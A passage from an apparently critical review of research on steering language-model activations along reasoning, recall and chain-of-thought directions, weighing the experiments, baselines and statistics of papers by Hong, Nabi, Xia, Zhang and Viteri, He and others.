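The projection also rose with GPT-4o's score. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.840 for the base LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 for the base Mistral. Some correlation was bound to appear, because the same scores had sorted the MMLU-Pro questions used to compute the direction. Hong and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recall form a spectrum, but the coefficients alone can't establish this. A direction that separated two equally large groups perfectly but ordered the questions within each group at random would still give a correlation of 0.75 if every question had a different score, and 0.87 if there were only two scores. Their plots are better evidence, because they show the projection rising gradually with the score.

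Another problem is that a direction computed from these scores may separate questions with numbers from questions without them. A question got 0.5 for containing numbers, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for unit conversions, and it lost 0.4 if the answer appeared word for word in a science textbook. A question with numbers and one calculation therefore scored 0.8. A legal question about a landlord's liability, one of the worked examples in the instructions to GPT-4o, scored only 0.35, even though it took several steps of reasoning according to the accompanying explanation.

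For the published version, three of the researchers scored 100 questions themselves. Hong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.851 between the average of these three researchers' scores and GPT-4o's scores. Because the researchers followed the same rules as GPT-4o, the correlation shows that GPT-4o applied the rules much as they would, but not whether the rules measure reasoning.

The same vector separates English physics questions from Chinese history questions, and German word problems from English trivia, which no list of English words could do. This is evidence against a purely superficial explanation. However, word problems contain numbers in every language, so the vector could still be detecting numbers. A harder test would compare legal or logical arguments without numbers to recall of dates and physical constants.

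### Steering along the direction

To test whether the direction affects answers, Hong and colleagues added αr to the activations of every question token at one layer. They used a positive α for the reasoning datasets and a negative one for the recall datasets. The table gives the four base models' accuracy, in percent, before and after steering.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA | C-Eval, humanities |
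|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

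Gemma gained 15.5 points on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions, while Mistral gained nothing on MGSM. Seven of the nine gains above five points were on MMLU-Pro. Across the 12 results on reasoning datasets, the median gain was 1.4 points. OLMo2's gain of 0.8 points on GSM8K amounts to ten or eleven more correct answers out of 1,319. All six datasets also supplied questions used to find the direction, so the table doesn't show whether steering helps with other kinds of problem.

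The choice of α makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers decided which mode suited each dataset, so a user would have to know the type of question before steering. They chose the size of α on validation questions, in steps of 0.05. Where steering did not help, they could end up with a value near zero, so the table was unlikely to show losses. Neither version of the paper by Hong and colleagues compares the results with those from a random vector tuned the same way.

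The consistent sign of the effect and the small size of the pushes both count in their favour. For small pushes, almost any vector that affects the answers will help with one sign and hurt with the other, but the helpful sign of a random vector should vary from model to model. Here a positive α helped with reasoning questions in all four models. In the tests where they varied α, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.15. Since r is the full difference between the two averages, the strongest push in those tests moved an activation by only 15 percent of that difference, whereas Shih and colleagues' Function Vectors were many times longer than the difference.

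Hong and colleagues also looked at 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B answered wrongly and whose projection disagreed with GPT-4o's score. When they pushed each projection towards the side GPT-4o's score indicated, accuracy rose from 0 to 21 percent. But accuracy could not have fallen, since they chose only questions with wrong answers. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so changing the answers at random would correct about a tenth of them. The experiment also doesn't show how many right answers the same pushes would make wrong.

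One of the corrected answers shows how ambiguous the labels are. The question was how fast a sound wave of frequency 4f travels if one of frequency f travels at speed v. Before steering, the model answered v/4, on the grounds that the wavelength is a quarter as long. After steering towards recall, it answered v, on the grounds that the speed of sound in air does not depend on frequency. Hong and colleagues classify the original mistake as overthinking, but it could equally be called bad reasoning, because the model did not multiply the shorter wavelength by the higher frequency.

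None of these experiments compares a written chain of thought with a direct answer. The models could write up to 200 tokens with or without steering, and the printed examples contain a few sentences of explanation in both conditions. Hong and colleagues say it remains unclear whether their direction can improve reasoning through chain-of-thought prompting. They also don't report answer lengths. If steering led a model to finish more of its answers within 200 tokens, its accuracy could rise without it reasoning any better.

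### Familiar problems with new numbers

Hong and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic to test the more ambitious claim that steering improves reasoning that carries over to new problems. GSM-Symbolic takes 100 problems from GSM8K as templates and generates 50 variants of each by changing the numbers and other details. Memorizing the original answers would be of little help to a model on these 5,000 variants.

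As they increased α from zero, accuracy rose on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic in all four models. As they lowered it below zero, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where it rose slightly at α = −0.05. They infer that the models had seen GSM8K problems in training and could partly rely on memory for them, whereas the GSM-Symbolic variants required reasoning. Accuracy on the MMLU-Pro recall questions instead rose steadily as α fell.

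The gains on GSM-Symbolic show that steering helps with more than the retrieval of stored answers. The explanation for the difference under negative α is less certain. The variants may be harder, so any disturbance could cause more errors on them than on GSM8K. The experiment included neither a random vector nor a set of new problems as easy as GSM8K, either of which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

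The opposite effects on arithmetic and recall are the best evidence that the direction controls something specific, but what it controls could still be quite simple. A positive α might make a model process the input more like a maths problem, and a negative α more like a trivia question, which would help on the matching dataset. Such a direction would be useful, but it would not separate valid from invalid reasoning within a maths problem.

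Reasoning and memorization may also not be opposite ends of one line. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) concluded that when language models memorize wrong labels in their training data, this memorization builds on their reasoning mechanisms rather than overriding them. A model could then use both at once, and a single number would poorly describe the balance between them.

An informal replication with small Llama-3.2 models also found higher accuracy on MMLU-Pro reasoning questions after steering. It too lacked a test with random vectors.

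### How much the words alone reveal

If the direction only distinguishes maths questions from trivia, a classifier given only the words of each question should do nearly as well. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 28 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The reasoning questions came from GSM8K and MATH, and the recall questions came from PopQA and TriviaQA.

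Nabi first compared only MATH and PopQA, but the maths problems were so much longer that token count alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing questions of nearly equal length left only 20 examples. Nabi therefore drew on all four datasets and matched reasoning and recall questions by length in bands of ten tokens, which gave 200 questions of each kind. On these 400 questions, length alone had an AUROC of 0.66.

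The difference in means now separated the two sets perfectly at its best layer, with an AUROC of 1.00. With a threshold, it classified 399 of the 400 questions correctly. The word classifier used TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is in other texts. Its AUROC was 0.991, and it classified 384 questions correctly, only 15 fewer than the difference in means did at the best of 28 layers.

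The direction's AUROC was about 0.992 at the first layer, nearly the same as the word classifier's. That layer comes before most of the model's processing, so the early separation probably comes from vocabulary and format. The AUROC was perfect by about layer 18. The later layers may add information about how to answer the question, or they may just combine the clues from the words more effectively. Nabi therefore claims only that one direction separates these groups of questions, and ran no steering experiments.

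In the same experiment, a linear probe that could use all 1,024 dimensions did no better than the single direction. Nabi takes this as evidence that the distinction doesn't require several directions, but the single direction was already perfect, so the comparison could not have revealed additional dimensions. The direction from the probe's weights also separated the groups perfectly at its best layer. Its cosine similarity with the difference in means averaged 0.85 over all layers and fell to about 0.73 around layer 15. Several somewhat different directions can therefore separate these questions almost equally well.

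A better test would include maths questions that need only recall, such as the name of a theorem, and puzzles about people or history that need several steps. It would then be much harder to tell reasoning questions from recall questions by their words, and clearer whether the activations contain anything more.

### Whether further training moves the direction

To test whether the direction is stable under further training, Nabi also compared against a public checkpoint of Qwen3-0.6B that another developer had trained on GSM8K with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

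The difference-in-means directions in the trained checkpoint and the base model had an average cosine of 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees. The cosine was high in the earliest layers and fell to 0.17 around layer 15. A new probe trained on the checkpoint's own activations still separated the questions with an AUROC of 1.00, so the checkpoint still encoded the distinction, but the best direction for reading it had changed. Nabi did not report how well the original direction separated the questions in the new checkpoint. Even with a low cosine, a vector from one model might still steer a related one.

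The size of the change depends on which model the checkpoint was trained from. Nabi writes that it was the Qwen3-0.6B base model, but Nabi did not train the checkpoint and gives no record of the training run. Alibaba publishes both a pretrained Qwen3-0.6B and a version with further training in reasoning. If the GRPO run started from the second, some of the rotation would come from Alibaba's training. The checkpoint and the base model clearly share an origin, because their first-layer activations for the same questions had an average cosine of 0.99, but this doesn't show which of the two Alibaba models the developer started from.

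Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found almost no rotation when they did the training themselves. They trained the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH problems and recomputed the direction at each checkpoint. By the end it had turned by 5.75 degrees in the smaller model and 4.86 in the larger one, so both cosines were above 0.99. The original direction still classified questions about as well as before. Its accuracy went from 0.926 to 0.924 in the smaller model and stayed above 0.84 in the larger one. The paper therefore did test the direction's stability, which Nabi describes as an untested assumption of its method.

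Both results could be correct. Xia and colleagues measured the direction only at the final layer, while Nabi averaged over all 28 layers and found the lowest cosines in the middle ones. Xia and colleagues' training also penalized moving too far from the original model and used the direction to set rewards, which may have helped preserve it. Measuring every layer during a run from a known base model would show which of these differences matters.

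### Using the direction to reward exploration

The stability matters to Xia and colleagues because their training method, DiRL, computes the direction once and keeps it fixed. They wanted to reward a model for trying different approaches to a problem without rewarding new variations on memorized patterns. They built the direction much as Hong and colleagues did, from a similar mix of datasets plus MATH problems that GPT-4o had sorted into reasoning and recall.

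During training, the model writes 16 responses to each problem. DiRL averages the activations over a response and projects the average onto the direction. A positive result puts the response in the reasoning group, and a result of zero or below puts it in the memorization group. A novelty score v between 0 and 1 then measures how different the response's effect on the model's weights would be from the effects of responses in the reasoning group. The original reward R is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the new reward is

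R′ = R + λv for the reasoning group

R′ = R − λv for the memorization group

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Xia and colleagues got their best results with λ = 1.5. At that value, a wrong response in the reasoning group with v = 1 receives 0.5, while a correct response in the memorization group with v = 1 receives −0.5. The method therefore relies heavily on the projection putting responses in the right group.

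On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, Qwen3-4B got 18.3 percent of its answers right after DiRL, compared with 10.4 percent after ordinary GRPO and 15.6 percent with the best competing method, which also rewards novelty but ignores the direction. On GPQA, the figures were 39.9, 32.3 and 35.9 percent, in the same order. When Xia and colleagues removed the division into two groups, scores fell on all four maths benchmarks they used.

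They did not replace the direction with a random one, or with one for an unrelated property such as formality, so dividing the responses into two groups might help in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Even after DiRL, 60 percent of the smaller model's responses to the AIME problems fell in the memorization group, which is odd because these problems are hard to solve from memory. Part of the reason may be that the boundary is at zero, which need not lie between the averages for reasoning and recall. In the earlier toy example, both averages were above zero.

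DiRL also takes a direction computed from the ends of questions and applies it to whole chains of thought. Xia and colleagues report the direction's accuracy on questions that were already labelled, either by GPT-4o or according to the dataset they came from. They report no comparable check on the responses, such as asking people which solutions followed a memorized pattern.

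## Adding the average difference between step-by-step and direct answers

Hong and colleagues computed their direction from different kinds of questions and never tested whether it makes a model write out steps. Zhang and Viteri had already run the first direct test, in September 2024, of whether adding the average difference in activations between step-by-step and immediate answers could replace a chain-of-thought prompt. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists only one other example from that year, by Hu and colleagues.

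### Building the vector and adding it

Zhang and Viteri used about 300 questions: 72 from Big-Bench Lite, a small mixed collection of tasks, 125 from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 100 from GSM8K. To each question they appended either "Answer the question thinking step by step" or "Answer the question immediately, without any elaboration". They averaged the activations at one layer over all tokens, subtracted, and averaged again over the questions:

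v = mean over questions of [mean over tokens of h(step by step) − mean over tokens of h(immediately)]

These averages include the text the model generated. With the first prompt, many of the tokens come from the middle of a worked solution, so the vector mixes a signal that steps should follow with patterns typical of worked solutions, such as numbers and equals signs. He and colleagues built a similar vector to compare with their sparse feature, but they used only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

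Zhang and Viteri added the vector v in two ways, choosing the layer and the coefficient c by grid search. In single injection, they added cv once, while the model processed the prompt. The effect can last because the model still attends to the altered activations as it generates its output. In continuous injection, they added cv at every step of the output. For Llama3 8B Instruct, they used layer 16 and c = 20 for single injection, and layer 13 and c = 1 for continuous injection. For Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, they used layer 15 and c = 10 for single injection, and layer 10 and c = 0.5 for continuous injection.

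A coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the average difference between the two conditions. The coefficient of 20 used for single injection in Llama moves it twenty times as far. Continuous injection therefore keeps each activation closer to its normal range, although it adds the difference at every token.

### Comparing steering with a prompt

The table gives accuracy in percent. ARC consists of school science questions, and the SAT questions come from the maths section of the American college admission test.

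| Model and method | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chain-of-thought prompt | 73.90 | 65.60 | 80.46 | 59.09 | 69.76 |
| Llama, single injection | 79.15 | 64.20 | 81.23 | 61.40 | 71.50 |
| Llama, continuous injection | 78.32 | 64.50 | 80.46 | 62.72 | 71.50 |
| Mistral, chain-of-thought prompt | 50.72 | 48.95 | 60.75 | 40.00 | 50.11 |
| Mistral, single injection | 51.40 | 48.20 | 66.64 | 38.70 | 51.24 |
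| Mistral, continuous injection | 48.20 | 52.30 | 62.70 | 42.30 | 51.38 |

On average, steering beat the prompt by 1.7 points in Llama and by 1.1 or 1.3 points in Mistral, depending on the injection method. Zhang and Viteri write that steering beat the prompt in Mistral on all four benchmarks, but this is true only if the better injection method is chosen for each benchmark. Continuous injection did worse than the prompt on GSM8K, and single injection did worse on MMLU and SAT maths.

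The reported results have no error bars, and some of the differences are small. The SAT section has 220 questions, so Llama's improvement from 59.09 to 62.72 percent amounts to eight more correct answers. Its gain of 5.25 points on GSM8K would be about 69 more correct answers on the full test set, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The most important omission is the unsteered model's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports that the closely related LLaMA 3.1 8B got 9 percent of GSM8K problems right when it had to answer immediately and 85 percent with a chain of thought. Zhang and Viteri's steered Llama scored 79 percent, so it was almost certainly writing steps. But it might have written them even without the vector, since instruction-tuned models often write steps when the prompt contains only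 a question.

In one of Zhang and Viteri's examples, the vector corrected Mistral's answer, but the model was already writing a chain of thought. The problem asks how many people four schools send to a basketball tournament if each sends a girls' team and a boys' team, with five players and a coach per team. Without the vector, Mistral worked out that each team had six people, but multiplied six by four schools and answered 24. With the vector, it added the two teams together first and correctly answered 48. A better test of whether the vector can start a chain of thought is to leave the request for an immediate answer in the prompt, as He and colleagues later did.

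Accuracy on the other benchmarks says less about whether the model wrote steps, because on tasks where steps make little difference, a steered model can match a prompted one without writing any. Across the 25 tasks that Mehrafarin and Konstas tested, a chain of thought raised LLaMA's accuracy by 23 points on average, but it raised accuracy by only 5 points on questions about sports and lowered it by 10 points on film recommendations.

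Zhang and Viteri's results give some support to two of the six claims. The vector may be sufficient to start a chain of thought, though the missing baseline leaves this open. The results are also limited evidence that it is complete, because the steered models roughly matched a prompt on four benchmarks, and the vector was built without questions from two of them, ARC and SAT maths. However, a similar vector that He and colleagues built from arithmetic problems transferred poorly to other tasks. Zhang and Viteri's experiment can't show that the direction is specific, because it had no random vector for comparison, or that it is necessary, because it included no ablation. They also didn't test whether the direction is readable or stable.

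### Contrasting correct answers with wrong ones

In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (ICLR 2025), Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich compared a model's activations on examples it answered correctly with those on examples it got wrong, instead of comparing step-by-step and direct answers. In another version, they replaced the wrong answers with strings of 75 random letters. Their vector is therefore about success at a task, which a model could achieve with or without written steps.

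They took the activations at the last token and added the resulting vector at the middle layer. For their main results, they used the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most, instead of the mean difference. These can point in very different directions. Suppose three pairs of examples have the differences (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1). The mean is (2, 0). Standard principal component analysis subtracts this mean first, which leaves only the variation in the second coordinate, so the first component is (0, 1), at right angles to the mean.

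The smallest models, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, had to continue sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to" with the right name, and steering helped slightly. A vector from sentences with the names in one order worked mostly on sentences with the other order, so Højer and colleagues suspected that it encoded the position of the right name, which is a narrower feature than reasoning.

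Højer and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on two harder tasks, bAbI deduction puzzles and GSM8K. In one bAbI puzzle, mice are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is a mouse, and the model has to name what Gertrude fears. For GSM8K, they computed the vector from 400 problems. Steering raised accuracy on both tasks, and the bAbI vector improved GSM8K accuracy almost as much as the GSM8K vector did. They take this as a sign that the vector captures something common to reasoning tasks.

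There are reasons to doubt this. The curve of GSM8K accuracy against steering strength was jagged, and the best result came at α = −2.6, within a range from −3 to 3. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the best strength could be negative, and the researchers had to try both signs. They plotted the whole range on the test questions, so the highest point is partly luck. They also scaled the vector to the length of a typical activation, so adding 2.6 times that vector is a very large change. Testing a random vector of the same length over the same range would have shown how much improvement to expect from the search alone.

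Højer and colleagues also measured how far steering changed the model's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They had expected it to grow linearly with α, but in several tests it grew quadratically. For small α, almost any vector would do the same, since

KL ≈ ½ α² rᵀFr

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the activation. The quadratic curve is therefore not evidence that the vector has anything to do with reasoning.

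In the GSM8K examples, the model wrote out its steps both with and without steering. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the model must find the total. The two solutions were the same until the steered model added that half of two is one bolt. It then answered 3, while the unsteered model answered 2.5. In another example, with α = 3, the steered model got the solution wrong because it calculated 180 − 0.3 × 180 as 120 instead of 126. These examples show that the vector can change a calculation within a chain of thought, but they don't show that it generally improves such calculations.

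### Moving from short to long chains of thought

Reasoning models write much longer chains, in which they plan, check their work and backtrack. Tang, Wang and colleagues tried to make ordinary instruction-tuned models do the same in *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (ACL 2025). They took the activations at the end of short and long solutions to the same maths problems and averaged the differences. They then added a tenth of this vector to the activation at the first token of the prompt, at a middle layer, and rescaled the result to the activation's original magnitude.

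In a transformer, the first token's activation doesn't depend on later tokens. If every prompt starts with the same token, its activation at that layer is the same for every question, both before and after the intervention, so the intervention works much like a soft prompt.

Tang and colleagues thought this general vector would not be enough for subjects such as physics, so they added a second one that depends on the question. They stored activations from ordinary short solutions in each subject. For each new question, they retrieved the activations for the eight most similar stored questions and added a tenth of their average at the last token of the prompt. The complete method, GLoRE, therefore isn't a test of a single direction, but removing one vector at a time shows what each contributes. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

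| Method | MATH, Qwen | MATH, Llama | GPQA, Qwen | GPQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt, no steering | 72.8 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 20.2 |
| Hu and colleagues' vector | 73.8 | 49.4 | 33.3 | 25.8 |
| Long-minus-short vector only | 74.2 | 50.6 | 32.3 | 26.8 |
| Retrieved vectors only | 73.4 | 49.8 | 33.8 | 25.8 |
| Both (GLoRE) | 76.2 | 51.6 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.8 | 50.2 | 35.4 | 29.3 |

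On its own, the fixed vector added 7 correct answers on 500 MATH questions in Qwen and 12 in Llama. On 198 GPQA questions, it added 3 and 13. On MATH, it did at least as well as the vector of Hu and colleagues, which is built by contrasting prompts with and without a request for a chain of thought. GLoRE beat fine-tuning on all four scores, but by only 2 to 7 questions.

As a control, Tang and colleagues kept the retrieved vectors but replaced the long-minus-short vector with the average activation from short solutions. Qwen then scored 73.6 percent on MATH, almost the same as with no fixed vector. With the average activation from long solutions, it scored 75.4 percent. Something about long solutions therefore matters, and pushing towards any worked solution is not enough.

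The vector might simply encode length. Steering made Qwen's answers longer, and Tang and colleagues did not compare it with a prompt that asks for a longer answer, or with a vector from long but careless solutions. Their plots show the activations of long and short solutions in separate clusters, which would also happen if the activations only reflected how much text the model had written. Tuning the steering strength and layer may also have helped, since they show the effect of different settings on the same MATH problems used in their results.

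### Letting a controller set the strength

In all these experiments, every question gets the same amount of the main vector. *Learning to Ponder* (He and Tang, 2025) keeps the contrast between "think step by step" and a direct answer but trains a small network to decide how much of the vector to add. At each token, this controller reads the activation and either adds another, smaller amount of the vector or stops and lets the model generate the token. Reinforcement learning rewards the controller for correct answers and penalizes it for extra computation, while the language model stays unchanged.

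On GSM8K, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct rose from 40 percent without a request for steps to 47 percent with the controller, while the average output fell from 469 tokens to 296. Shorter answers are surprising from a vector meant to increase deliberation, but the reward favours short answers. The "direct" baseline also didn't elicit direct answers, because its prompt only asked the model to solve the problem. Those answers averaged 469 tokens, almost as long as the chain-of-thought baseline's 477.

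The token limit may explain some of the gains. He and Tang stopped all outputs at 500 tokens, and on a set of 500 MATH problems both Qwen baselines averaged exactly 500.00 tokens, so the limit cut off every answer. A method that shortens answers can score higher there just by letting the model finish. He and Tang also report that computation on GSM8K fell by a factor of several thousand, which is implausible because the same model still wrote about two thirds as many tokens. They did not test the vector at a constant strength or put a random vector through the controller, so it isn't clear that the direction contributed anything.

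### Does adding a vector damage the text?

*Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (Wang, Ma and Xu, AAAI 2026) objects to adding any fixed vector, because the vector ignores differences between questions and nothing limits how far it moves an activation. If the resulting activation is unlike those the later layers usually receive, the model may stop writing fluent text.

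Their alternative starts with a small nonlinear classifier f that estimates the probability that an activation h belongs to a chain of thought. They trained it on 2,000 pairs of responses that Mistral-7B had written to GSM8K problems and GPT-4 had sorted. When f is below 0.5 for a new token, the method changes the activation in small steps:

h ← h + η[∇ log f(h) − λ(h − h₀)] + noise

Here h₀ is the original activation, η is the step size, and the gradient ∇ log f(h) points in the direction that raises log f(h) fastest. The λ term pulls the activation back towards h₀ more strongly the further it has moved. The process stops when f exceeds 0.9 or after 200 steps.

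The nonlinear classifier is what lets the direction vary. If f were a linear probe, f(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ converts the score into a probability, the gradient would be

∇ log f(h) = (1 − f(h)) w

which always points along w. The method would then still push along one direction, only less hard as the activation approached the goal.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with adding a difference in means, a principal component or the weights of a linear probe, and with two other ways of editing activations. They tested four base models of up to 7 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Their method scored highest in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. In nine combinations, adding a difference in means gave lower accuracy than leaving the model alone. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B got 11.3 percent right without steering, 13.4 percent with the difference in means, 15.9 percent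 with the probe's weights and 17.2 percent with their method. Gemma-7B's scores, in the same order, were 21.6, 23.6, 26.8 and 28.8 percent.

The comparison favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues fixed the strength of the added vectors at 1 and added them at every layer where their own method operated, typically half of the model's layers. When they separately varied the strength of the probe's vector, accuracy rose up to a strength of about 2 without reaching that of the new method, and at higher strengths both accuracy and fluency collapsed. This supports their objection to large pushes, but the objection applies less to the method of Tang and colleagues, who made a small push and then restored the activation's original length.

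The differences between methods are also close to the uncertainty in the results. For what appear to be the same settings, Wang and colleagues report 17.24 percent for Mistral on GSM8K in one table and 18.24 percent in two others. This one-point discrepancy is most of their method's lead over the probe's vector. They give no error bars, although their method adds random noise.

None of the methods brought out much reasoning in Mistral. GPT-4o rated the outputs from 0 for a bare answer to 1 for a detailed chain of thought, and the new method averaged 0.25. Wang and colleagues used a plain question-and-answer template and did not test a chain-of-thought prompt as a baseline. Hong and colleagues used a different prompt and measured 35.1 percent for a later version of the same model before any steering, about twice the best score here.

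### One average or a direction for each question

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested more directly whether an average loses something that individual questions need. They ran LLaMA 3.1 8B with a chain-of-thought prompt and saved the activation at layer 29 for each token it wrote. They then copied these activations, one at a time, into the last position of a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. On average, 17 percent of them made the model answer correctly. For each question, they computed

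d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

where c⁺ is the average of the activations that led to a correct answer and c⁻ the average of those that did not. They rotated the final activation of the direct prompt onto d, without changing its length, and let the model continue.

Adding a separate direction for each question raised average accuracy across 25 tasks from 46 percent for direct answers to 85 percent, compared with 69 percent for a written chain of thought. The outputs averaged only 19 tokens. When Mehrafarin and Konstas instead added the average of the directions for all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 percent, even on the questions included in the average. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with 52 percent for direct answers, 86 percent with separate directions and 50 percent with the average.

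The method needs the correct answer to sort the activations, so it could not be used to reach 85 percent on new questions. Layer 29 is also near the end of this 32-layer model, so each direction may partly encode the answer itself. Averaging the directions across questions would remove that information, because the answers differ.

The result does not contradict Zhang and Viteri, who used a different contrast at a much earlier layer. Their vector only has to get the model to write steps, and the model can then work out each answer itself.

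## Starting a chain of thought with a single sparse feature

A vector that only has to get a model to start writing steps may not need everything that a difference in means contains. In *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought: A Latent Computational Mode in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in January 2026, He and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split that difference into separate features, then looked for one that could start a chain of thought by itself. The revised version has a more modest title, about triggering chain of thought, and contains the strongest evidence so far that one direction can act as a trigger.

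### Finding the feature

He and colleagues gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training problems twice, once asking for a direct answer and once asking for steps. They recorded the activation at one layer just before the model chose its first output token, and passed it through the autoencoder. For each feature k they computed

Δₖ = (mean of zₖ with a request for steps) − (mean of zₖ with a request for a direct answer)

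and kept the features with the largest differences in either direction. Like any difference in means, this also picks up the wording of the prompts. The researchers then turned up each candidate separately on held-out training problems and kept the ones with a consistently positive effect, which removes features for wording unless the wording itself helped.

To turn a feature up, they changed its value aₖ before the autoencoder's nonlinear function φ:

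aₖ′ = aₖ + α × (mean of |aₖ|)

They then decoded the result and, to keep out reconstruction errors, added only the change in the reconstruction to the activation:

h′ = h + (ĥ′ − ĥ)

Suppose the mean of |aₖ| is 0.2, α is 15, and φ sets negative values to zero. Steering then adds 3 to aₖ. If aₖ starts at −0.5, the feature's value rises from 0 to 2.5, and if aₖ starts at 0.4, the value rises to 3.4. The size of the resulting change to the activations differs a little between questions, but its direction is always the feature's column in W_dec. For feature 8629 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, α was 15. In every model, steering was applied only at the first step of the output.

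### Results in six models

He and colleagues chose the layer, features and steering strength for each model on validation problems and kept them fixed for all three benchmarks. The logic puzzles are one task from Big-Bench Hard, in which the model must work out the order of three objects. Each cell shows percent accuracy with direct answers, then with steering, and then, in brackets, with a chain-of-thought prompt.

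| Model | Features steered | GSM8K | Logic puzzles | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1 | 24.5 → 73.3 (79.3) | 50.8 → 61.6 (77.2) | 28.7 → 28.2 (20.7) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 1 | 46.7 → 88.8 (96.1) | 94.0 → 93.6 (100.0) | 41.9 → 44.9 (19.7) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9 → 60.6 (59.7) | 39.6 → 66.4 (82.8) | 26.7 → 24.7 (15.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5 → 60.0 (61.1) | 83.2 → 88.4 (98.8) | 32.8 → 27.7 (18.8) |
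| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 8.4 → 74.0 (78.1) | 59.6 → 65.6 (50.0) | 30.8 → 21.7 (26.2) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 18.2 → 70.9 (92.7) | 86.4 → 95.6 (95.2) | 32.3 → 33.3 (24.4) |

The GSM8K gains are far too large to be due to chance. In the two LLaMA models, steering produced 89 and 85 percent of the prompt's improvement. The steered answers were also much shorter, averaging 83 tokens in the 8B model, compared with 234 for the prompted answers. Part of this difference comes from the prompt, which required three numbered stages and a closing sentence in a fixed form.

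Steering randomly chosen features from the same layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B gave an average accuracy of 26.1 percent over ten runs, barely above the 24.5 percent for direct answers. This comparison slightly favours feature 8629, because it was selected from many candidates. Steering strength also depended on each feature's typical value, so the random features may have been steered less strongly. But neither problem could plausibly explain the 47-point gap between feature 8629 and the random features.

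One feature was enough only in the LLaMA models, while the others needed five or ten. Adding several features in nearly fixed proportions is nearly the same as adding one combined vector, so these results are compatible with a single direction, though not with a single sparse feature.

On the logic puzzles, steering achieved less of the prompt's improvement. It achieved about 41 percent in LLaMA-3.1-8B and did not help in the 70B model. Steering raised Gemma-3-4B's score even though the prompt lowered it.

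The method also worked when He and colleagues applied it to a model that had already learned to write long chains of thought, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Steering raised the model's accuracy from 36.8 to 74.8 percent on GSM8K and from 41.6 to 96.4 percent on the logic puzzles, both within three points of its score with a chain of thought.

Different datasets led to mostly different features. The researchers repeated the search on GPQA and on the logic puzzles, then compared the 25 best candidates from each dataset using Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. GSM8K and GPQA shared five features (a similarity of 0.11), GSM8K and the puzzles shared four (0.09), and GPQA and the puzzles shared eleven (0.28). Two random lists from an autoencoder with tens of thousands of features would usually share none, but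 the overlap is still low if all three searches were meant to find the same thing.

The overlap may understate how similar the directions are, because two features with different numbers can point in similar directions. The paper does not give the angles between them. In the steering tests, a feature found on GPQA improved accuracy on GSM8K and the logic puzzles. As with the steering vectors for personality traits, more than one vector seems able to produce the effect.

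### GPQA and the output limit

Steering gave little or no improvement on GPQA. He and colleagues say this is because GPQA does not depend much on multi-step reasoning, since the chain-of-thought prompt did not help either. But the prompted scores are suspiciously low. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent, and five of the six prompted models scored below that. LLaMA-3.3-70B fell from 41.9 percent with direct answers to 19.7 percent with a chain of thought.

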